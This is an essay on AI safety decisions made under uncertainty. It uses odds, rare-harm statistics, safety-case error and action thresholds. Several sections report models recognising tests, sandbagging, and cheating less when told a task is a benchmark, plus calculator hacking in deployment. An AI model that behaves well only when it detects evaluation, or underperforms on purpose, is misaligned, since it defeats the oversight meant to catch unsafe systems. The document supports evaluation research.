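# Acting under unresolvable uncertainty about whether an AI system is safe: thresholds and collective decisions

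## The decision and the kinds of doubt

The developers of powerful AI systems, and the governments that oversee them, regularly have to decide whether to take the next step with a system before anyone can show that the step is safe. These systems are general-purpose software that learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. In older safety-critical industries, a product often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but nobody can yet set and verify such a threshold for general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, concludes that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

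It is hard to tell whether an AI system is safe partly because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that developers write. Training adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs score well on an objective that captures only part of what the developers want. Researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output, so testing is the main source of evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results from before deployment do not reliably predict what a system does afterwards.

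More testing or research removes some of this doubt. *Unresolvable uncertainty* is the doubt that no feasible test or research would remove before the decision has to be made. A decision-maker who faces it can either *proceed*, which means taking the next step with the system, or *hold back*, which means not taking it yet. A system is unsafe for a given step if taking that step would cause serious harm, so the same model may be safe for one use and unsafe for another.

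### Four decisions, and who takes them

The earliest decision is whether to start a training run. Pre-training, the first and largest stage, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Later stages refine the model, some through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs the developer wants and penalises others. Before a run starts, there is no new model to test, so the developer has to reason from earlier models and the state of its own security. Two leading US companies delayed training runs in 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei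 Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company as saying that no incident prompted the delay.

A developer can use a new model inside the company before releasing it to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on this practice, predicts that companies will use the world's most advanced systems internally first. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal use differs from public use: the company may configure the model differently, the model has privileged access, and it does high-stakes work. Outsiders learn about internal use only if the company chooses to disclose it. A drug company, by contrast, must submit detailed trial protocols to the US regulator before and during testing.

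*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes staff who disagree about whether to release their companies' strongest models, keep them internal or stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal still allows the company to use it, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Release gives people outside the company access to the model. A developer can offer the model through a website or programming interface it controls, where it can monitor use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It can instead publish the model's weights, the internal numbers set in training, for anyone to download. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the model's safeguards more easily.

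The remaining decision is how much authority to give a system, meaning which accounts, tools and money it may use and what it may do without a person's approval. This decision matters most for agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. The developer sets the default permissions, but a firm that builds a product on the model, or a single user in a hurry, can widen them.

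Developers mostly decide for themselves whether to train a model, use it internally or release it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also assesses how much risk remains with the safeguards in place and advises management on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, the framework requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

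Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which it describes as a voluntary framework, Anthropic writes Risk Reports that give its reasons for going ahead. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve when those reasons rest partly on low marginal risk, meaning that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

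The US government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 seeks a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) notes that the review is voluntary. In September the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirement. California and the European Union do impose some legal duties, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its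 practices fit them. In the United States, though, the company that built a model still normally decides what happens to it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decision-maker can err by proceeding with an unsafe system (a *false clearance*) or by holding back a safe one (a *false alarm*). No policy rules out both errors while doubt remains. For example, a developer that holds back at the slightest doubt will never make a false clearance, but it will hold back every safe system it has doubts about.

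Developers often look for a middle course by changing the system and then proceeding. In 2025 several released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was still a decision to proceed. The safeguards presumably lowered the chance of harm, but if they were too weak, the release was a false clearance.

Holding back an AI system can also do harm. If a safe system would have sped up the search for a treatment, delaying its release harms the patients who need that treatment. Bengio and colleagues, whose subject is risk, point out that general-purpose AI is already useful in healthcare, research and education. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI either deprives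 people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast is reckless. His company makes money by building AI, which is a reason to give his argument somewhat less weight, but the harm from delaying a useful, safe system is real regardless of who points it out.

People disagree about how much would be lost by holding back. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible to allow time for a deal with China. But Lifland also thinks the losses from holding back can become too great. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, he would have the United States resume research, as slowly as it can without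 losing.

A false clearance is also easier to discover than a false alarm, because the resulting harm tends to expose it. A false alarm usually stays hidden, because an unused system builds no safety record and the people it would have helped do not know who they are. Decision-makers who learn only from visible mistakes will therefore learn more about false clearances than about false alarms. How much doubt they should accept depends on the losses from each error, and a later section derives an action threshold from those losses.

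### Three kinds of doubt

A developer who says "we are not sure this is safe" may be in one of three different positions, depending on what further testing would do.

Testing quickly resolves some doubts. For example, researchers have found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense can get around a model's training to refuse it. A developer worried about this weakness in a new model can test many rephrased requests and have a good answer within days. The decision is rarely hard because the developer can wait for that answer.

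Other doubts, such as those about failures that are rare or appear only when real people use a system, shrink only a little with each new piece of evidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of models that researchers had trained further to sound warm and empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests. In a medical study, models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers when researchers looked across more than 300,000 real interactions, and evidence on that scale takes time to collect.

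Scientific understanding may come more slowly still. Lifland believes that making the risk from advanced AI very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not expect researchers to learn within a year or two how to align superintelligent AI (make it pursue the aims its developers intend) with high confidence. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. Both are informed judgements, made without measurements, about how fast a field will move.

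Testing can no longer reduce doubt about a system's safety when every remaining test would give the same result whether the system is safe or not. This could happen if the system recognises tests. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use, and that experimenters have seen models underperform in evaluations, which is known as sandbagging. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will keep passing the tests it detects, however many are run. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the behaviour may not carry over to real deployment. Testing also can't reduce doubt about a failure that nobody has thought of, because nobody has written a test for it.

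Doubt is unresolvable in the sense used here if it has stopped shrinking or is shrinking too slowly to be resolved before the deadline. For a company that must decide in March, a question that would take five years of study to answer is as open as one that no study could answer. The boundaries between these kinds of doubt can also move, since a new method for inspecting a model's internal workings might make it possible to test something that couldn't be tested before.

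### The evidence dilemma

Governments meet the same difficulty on a larger scale, and Bengio and colleagues have given it a name, the "evidence dilemma". The abilities of the best systems improve noticeably from month to month. Evidence about their effects takes much longer to gather, and a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. A government that acts early may fix an ineffective or even harmful measure in place. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. ("Acting" in this context means intervening, so for the system concerned it will often amount to holding back.)

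Rules based on computing power show how an early measure can become outdated. Some governments set legal duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This made sense while better models came mainly from bigger training runs, but developers have since learned to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when it is used. A training threshold does not count that computation, so it may miss some of the systems its drafters meant to cover.

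Waiting is worth the risk only if better evidence is coming, and often it isn't, or it won't reach the people who need it. Developers keep private much of what they know about how their models did on internal tests and what safety problems came up in training. Testing before deployment has also become less reliable as models get better at detecting it. A government that waits while doubt is slowly shrinking at least learns something, but once doubt has stopped shrinking, it runs all the risks of delay and gains nothing unless someone invents a better test. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their statement of the dilemma does not separate these cases or weigh the harms of acting early against those of waiting.

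### Bayes' rule and the running example

Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when evidence arrives, makes the difference between slow doubt and stuck doubt exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that a system is unsafe are the probability that it is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe, so a 20% chance of being unsafe means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is:

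**odds after a result = odds before it × likelihood ratio**

The *likelihood ratio* of a test result is its probability if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is safe. The main result of interest here is a *clean result*, which means that nobody saw harmful behaviour in a test or series of tests.

Passing a test is evidence that a system is safe only to the extent that an unsafe system would have failed. Suppose a test brings out harmful behaviour in half of all unsafe systems and never in a safe one. A clean result then has probability 0.5 if the system is unsafe and 1 if it is safe, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the odds that the system is unsafe were 1 to 4 before the test (a probability of 20%), a clean result halves them to 1 to 8 (about 11%). If unsafe systems pass as often as safe ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 20% however many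 times the developer repeats the test.

Later sections return to a single example. A developer has a new system and has already run the tests that settle the easy questions. It divides its remaining belief among three possibilities:

| Possibility | Probability at the start | Likelihood ratio of each clean series of tests |
|---|---|---|
| The system is safe | 80% | (basis of comparison) |
| It is unsafe in a way that tests can reveal | 17% | 0.8 |
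| It is unsafe in a way that no available test reveals | 3% | 1 |

With three possibilities, each likelihood ratio compares one kind of unsafe system with a safe one. If a safe system always produces a clean series, a ratio of 0.8 means that a system with a detectable fault produces one four times in five. Such tests are weak, so the probability of a detectable fault falls slowly. A ratio of 1 means that a system with an undetectable fault produces clean results as often as a safe one. After a clean series, the developer multiplies the 17% probability of a detectable fault by 0.8, leaves the 80% and the 3% unchanged, and rescales all three to total 100%. It can repeat this after every further clean series, as long as each one tests the system in a new way.

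The figures are illustrative. In a real case, the 3% would be the hardest to defend, because a developer could not check it with any of its existing tests.

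## Why confidence in safety can rise slowly or stop rising

In the running example, a clean series of tests is weak evidence against a detectable fault and no evidence against an undetectable one. Developers of real systems have several reasons to expect both kinds of fault. The simplest is that some serious harms are so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them.

### Rare harms

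Suppose a system responds harmfully to a fraction p of a certain kind of request, and a developer tries n independent requests of that kind. The system has a chance of 1 − p of getting through each one without harm, so its chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any harm rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they leave standing solves the equation

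**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. After n clean trials, we can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below about 3/n. The limit is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used collection, has 520 test requests. A model that answers all 520 harmlessly could still respond harmfully to 0.57% of such requests. If a service received 100,000 of them a day, that rate would produce about 570 harmful answers daily.

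Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should shift belief, by working out how many clean prompts it takes to change the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate.

| Harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 1,386 | 9,204 |
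| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test collections that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a hundredfold shift in belief would take more than forty times as many. This number depends somewhat on which hypotheses are compared. If the rival hypothesis is that the model never does harm, about half as many prompts would be enough, but that is still far more than any of these collections contains.

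A test of only 520 prompts can still be useful. If the harm rate in question is 1 in 100, a run with no failures is strong evidence, and Kaur finds that it carries 1.4 times as much weight as a single observed failure. But many collections contain families of near-identical prompts, and a model that handles one member of a family will probably handle the rest. With families of 25 and even a modest correlation within them, 520 prompts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

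Aviation engineers faced this problem with flight-control software, some of which had to have a failure probability of about one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated that running a single copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and that running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

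In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for T hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is T/(T + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only even odds of a thousand more, and even odds of a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing. Someone who was already nearly certain that the program is reliable can still be nearly certain after the test, but hardly any of that certainty will have come from it.

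Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that after 40 failures and repairs in a military command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130, the ratio had risen to 70. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

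An AI developer does have an advantage over the engineers of 1993, since running thousands of copies of a model at once is routine. Littlewood and Strigini agreed in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that fast, cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, but added that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the check that marks an answer right or wrong is reliable. They also objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

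### Tests unlike real use

The rule of three applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two collections of test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the tests match genuine attacks. But if harm occurs only in situations that are common in use and almost absent from the tests, it can be frequent however many tests the system passes.

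Developers can narrow this gap by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Its researchers take conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies is their forecast of the rate after release. They checked the forecasts across several releases, using types of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the 13 cases where they could compare methods, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times.

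The forecasts of actual rates were good overall, but one was far too low. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in a form of cheating called calculator hacking about 1.7 times per 100,000 conversation turns, and the actual rate was 35.2, roughly 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay did not fully reproduce the conditions of real use, such as the tools available to the model. Williams and colleagues also set a detection threshold of about 3 in 100,000 for new kinds of misaligned behaviour, so a harm that occurs once in a million conversations could easily be missed. A replay of old conversations also contains few of the uses that only the new model makes possible.

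A mismatch between tests and use can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents react to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models did better in real use than in comparable tests. A developer that holds back after every failed test will therefore sometimes be responding to a false alarm.

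### Systems that recognise tests

A mismatch between tests and real use is most dangerous when the system can detect it, because an unsafe system could then behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In each family of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

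Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. The evidence is mixed on whether models act on that recognition unprompted. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet the researchers saw no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model remarked that refusing might be the correct answer in a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction.

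Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation are more informative than such comparisons, because episodes that look like tests may differ from the rest in other ways. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a good deal. The agent did better when they named the right purpose and worse when they named a wrong one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists several studies that found an effect and one that found at most a small effect in open-weight models.

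*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that its author calls very tentative. peralice gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, but if the result holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognises as tests will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

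Developers can't tell from what a model writes how often it recognises that it is being tested. The trade site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was in a safety test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may just have mentioned fewer of the ones it recognised. Li and colleagues treat how often a model mentions being tested as a lower bound on how often it is aware of it.

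More tests of the same kind add little if the system might recognise that it is being tested. Ten clean results count as ten pieces of evidence only if an unsafe system that passed the first test had an independent chance of failing the second, and a system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test has no such chance. Kaur makes this point using information theory. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that policy, so all the results together can reveal no more about the model's safety than the policy would.

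A different kind of test can still help. In the study by Williams and colleagues, models given replayed conversations suspected a test about as rarely as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

### Errors in the safety argument

To justify proceeding, someone has to argue from the test results that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers increasingly present this as a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence. If the argument rests on a mistaken assumption, tests that rely on the same assumption won't reveal the mistake.

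Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

**P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)**

A safety report supplies only the first of these quantities, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose the report puts that at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, which makes the total risk about a thousand times the report's figure.

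One in a thousand is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, if every medical journal got the scrutiny of the leading ones, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. They also describe a flaw in the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One analysis behind the report used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for billions of years, but nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but the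 experts who relied on the report had missed the flaw.

The correction matters most when the claimed risk is very small. If a report already puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw makes almost no difference. Nobody can yet defend a figure like one in a billion for a powerful AI system, but the correction is still large for less extreme claims. For example, a safety case might put the probability that a system is unsafe at 0.1%. If the case has a 5% chance of being flawed, and a flaw would leave a 20% chance that the system is unsafe, the overall probability is about 1.1%. Further tests that lowered the 0.1% to zero would reduce the total only to 1%.

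A second, independent argument for safety shrinks the doubt left by the first, because both would have to fail. Ord and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that, if every argument might be flawed, nothing could ever count as safe. They cite a later report on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which offered three arguments against danger from black holes, each of which still held if the ones before it failed. An AI developer can do the same, as long as the arguments are independent. Three safety arguments that all assume the model did not recognise its tests are not independent, because an error in that assumption would undermine all three.

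### New models and old evidence

Even good evidence loses some of its value when the developer replaces or retrains the model. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose products have all met their reliability target so far. If nothing else is known, and the products are alike in the relevant ways, then after n successes the probability that the next product will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is 86% after five successes and still only 95% after twenty. They thought these figures were probably optimistic, because a new product is never quite like the old ones and nobody had a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

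Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a program is fixed, the only apparent way to be confident that the fix introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time again. Retraining an AI model to remove one unwanted behaviour changes parameters that also produce the rest of its behaviour, so its developer has at least as much reason to repeat old tests.

New models can also misbehave in new ways. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so a list of tests written for its predecessor would not have included it. Findings about how models respond to tests become outdated just as quickly. Four days before testing Fable 5.2, peralice published a post about how models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are in a test, but Fable 5.2 did not fit that description.

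### The example's path to its risk floor

In the running example, rare harms and unrepresentative tests are reasons for the weak likelihood ratio of 0.8. Tests that the system recognises as tests, and failures nobody has thought of, are reasons for the 3% that no available test reveals.

By the updating rule given with the example, the probability that the system is unsafe after n clean series is

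**(17 × 0.8ⁿ + 3) / (80 + 17 × 0.8ⁿ + 3)**

| Clean series | Unsafe, detectable | Unsafe, undetectable | Unsafe in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.0% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| No limit | 0% | 3.6% | 3.6% |

The first five series lower the total by more than ten percentage points. The eleventh to twentieth together lower it by less than two points, and unlimited further testing would lower it by only about 0.2 points more. The total never falls below 3/83, or 3.6%. This is the *risk floor*, the level below which further testing or safety work cannot bring the estimated risk. The probability of an undetectable fault rises from 3% to 3.6%, because clean results lower the probability of detectable faults and so raise the probability of every other possibility.

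The floor depends almost entirely on how the developer divided its doubt before testing. If it had split the initial 20% evenly between detectable and undetectable faults, the floor would be about 11%. If it had assigned 19% to detectable faults and 1% to undetectable ones, the floor would be 1.2%. Two developers could therefore get the same clean results from the same tests and have floors that differ by a factor of about nine, because they started from different judgements that the tests could not check.

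This progress can also be lost. Suppose the developer has ten clean series, retrains the system, and judges that only five of them still apply. Its estimate rises from 5.7% back to 9.7%.

### Other sources of confidence

A developer might reply that the example assumes a poor way of testing and that it could do better, most directly by using sharper tests. Kaur considers a testing campaign in which experts adapt their attacks as they go, drawing out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Kaur calculates that one such campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list when the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. In the running example, a single clean campaign would lower the developer's estimate from 20% to 5.8%, about as far as ten of the weak series would. A second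 would lower it to 3.9%.

The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the two percentages. Five clean repetitions of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones provide less evidence of safety than one clean run of a campaign that succeeds against 90% and 10%. The developer can only measure the 90% rate by trying the campaign on models it knows to be unsafe, such as ones it has deliberately trained to misbehave. Kaur observes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the success rates. The 10% rate is even harder to measure, because it requires models known to be acceptable. Each campaign also counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the experts choose each prompt based on the last answer.

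Sharper tests make progress much faster, but they lower the 3.6% floor only if they can catch a kind of fault that no earlier test could. Trials on models known to be unsafe give some evidence that they can. But if the new system recognises the test and those models did not, the success rate measured in the trials overstates the campaign's power, as Kaur notes.

Understanding a model's internals could lower the floor more directly, because it does not depend on the model misbehaving during the test. Researchers can already find signals inside some models that distinguish tests from real use, and Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering those signals changed safety-relevant behaviour. Anthropic uses related methods in its audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested had shaped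 a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema complains, the company gave little indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

So the methods can reveal that a test is compromised, but they do not yet show what the model would have done if it were not. If an inspection could reliably expose half of the faults that tests miss, a clean inspection would cut the example's floor from 3.6% to about 1.8%. The developer would need to justify that fraction, presumably by hiding such faults in practice models and seeing how many the inspectors found, though faults that arise by accident in training may look different from planted ones.

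The remaining source of evidence is experience in use. A developer can release a system to a limited group, watch what happens and widen access gradually. The developer does not have to guess how people will use the system, and the model has no test to recognise, although it could still behave differently if it inferred that someone was monitoring it. Experience can therefore expose some faults that were undetectable before release. But the developer has to release the system, at least on a small scale, to gain this experience, so it is a poor way to learn about irreversible harm.

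The rule of three also applies to operating experience. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight control computers failed almost simultaneously at touchdown in Taipei in June 2020. The failure disabled the spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped the aircraft about 30 feet before the end of the runway. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another known case of this kind. By the rule of three, a clean record of that length would rule out a failure rate above about one in 2.9 million flights, but not a lower rate that is still above zero.

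Combining these sources is better than relying on any one of them, though the gain may be smaller than a developer would hope. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that came from a team with a good record and had also passed a long test without failure. They concluded that the two facts together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Their examples required extreme reliability, and a developer content with a 2% chance of being wrong may gain more from combining evidence. In the running example, new evidence can move the floor only if an undetectable fault would have changed that evidence.

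### What formal proofs leave open

A better test might lower the floor in the example. A mathematical proof that nobody can ever verify safety would be a far stronger obstacle, and people sometimes suggest that one exists. The closest general result is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It implies that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible computer program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have the property or none do. If being safe means never producing a certain kind of output, no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones.

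However, a developer needs an answer about only one program, and the theorem does not rule that out. Programmers do prove properties of particular programs, especially ones they write with the proof in mind. The theorem does not even apply to a model that reads and writes text of limited length, because someone could in principle try every input. This is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different inputs that are just 1,000 fragments long.

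Kaur proves a narrower impossibility. For any fixed number of prompts, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm cannot shift belief by a required amount. With 100,000 prompts and a requirement to halve the odds, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. The proof assumes that the prompts act as independent trials, and Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing could do better. The result limits one kind of evidence, and a developer can look for another kind.

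A proof that a system is safe still leaves room for doubt. People and proof-checking software make mistakes, although Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce these greatly. They thought it was a more fundamental problem that a proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. For an AI system that deals with the public, the description would have to define harm precisely and predict how people will use what the system tells them. In 1993 they hoped that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they could not name one for which proofs already did.

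## How much confidence is enough to act

In the running example, even unlimited testing leaves a 3.6% chance that the system is unsafe. The developer still has to proceed or hold back, and it can choose by comparing the expected loss from each.

### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. If the developer proceeds, it makes an error only if the system is unsafe, so its expected loss is p times the cost of a false clearance. If it holds back, it makes an error only if the system is safe, so its expected loss is 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm. Proceeding is at least as good as holding back when

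**p × cost of a false clearance ≤ (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm**

The *loss ratio*, L, is the cost of a false clearance divided by the cost of a false alarm. Dividing both sides by the cost of a false alarm and by 1 − p gives p/(1 − p) ≤ 1/L, so the developer should proceed if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1 to L. As a probability, this is

**p ≤ 1/(1 + L)**

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the highest probability that the system is unsafe at which proceeding is still the better choice. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and it falls as false clearances become worse relative to unnecessary delays. Kaur derives the same rule and uses it to calculate how strong the evidence must be. For example, a regulator who starts at even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence that divides the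 odds of the system being unsafe by 100.

Each loss is the difference in outcome between proceeding and holding back with the same system. So a company that defends a release by saying it adds little risk is, in effect, arguing for a lower loss ratio.

Here is what the rule implies for the running example at three loss ratios:

| Loss ratio | Action threshold | Clean series needed | Probability of being unsafe at that point |
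|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 6 | 8.5% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 13 | 4.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | No number is enough | Never below 3.6% |

The developer can reach a decision in each of these cases despite lasting doubt. With a loss ratio of 20, it can proceed after 13 clean series, even though about three quarters of its remaining doubt concerns faults that its tests cannot reveal. With a loss ratio of 100, it should hold back, and more tests of the same kind will not change that. The odds of an undetectable fault are 3 to 80, so clean results can justify proceeding only if the loss ratio is below 80/3, or about 27.

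The answer can depend on small differences in the initial estimates, though. Suppose the loss ratio is 20 and the developer had initially put the chance of an undetectable fault at 4% instead of 3%, and the chance of a detectable one at 16%. No number of clean series would then bring the total chance of a fault down to the threshold. Two people would reach opposite decisions because they differ by one percentage point on a matter that no available test can settle.

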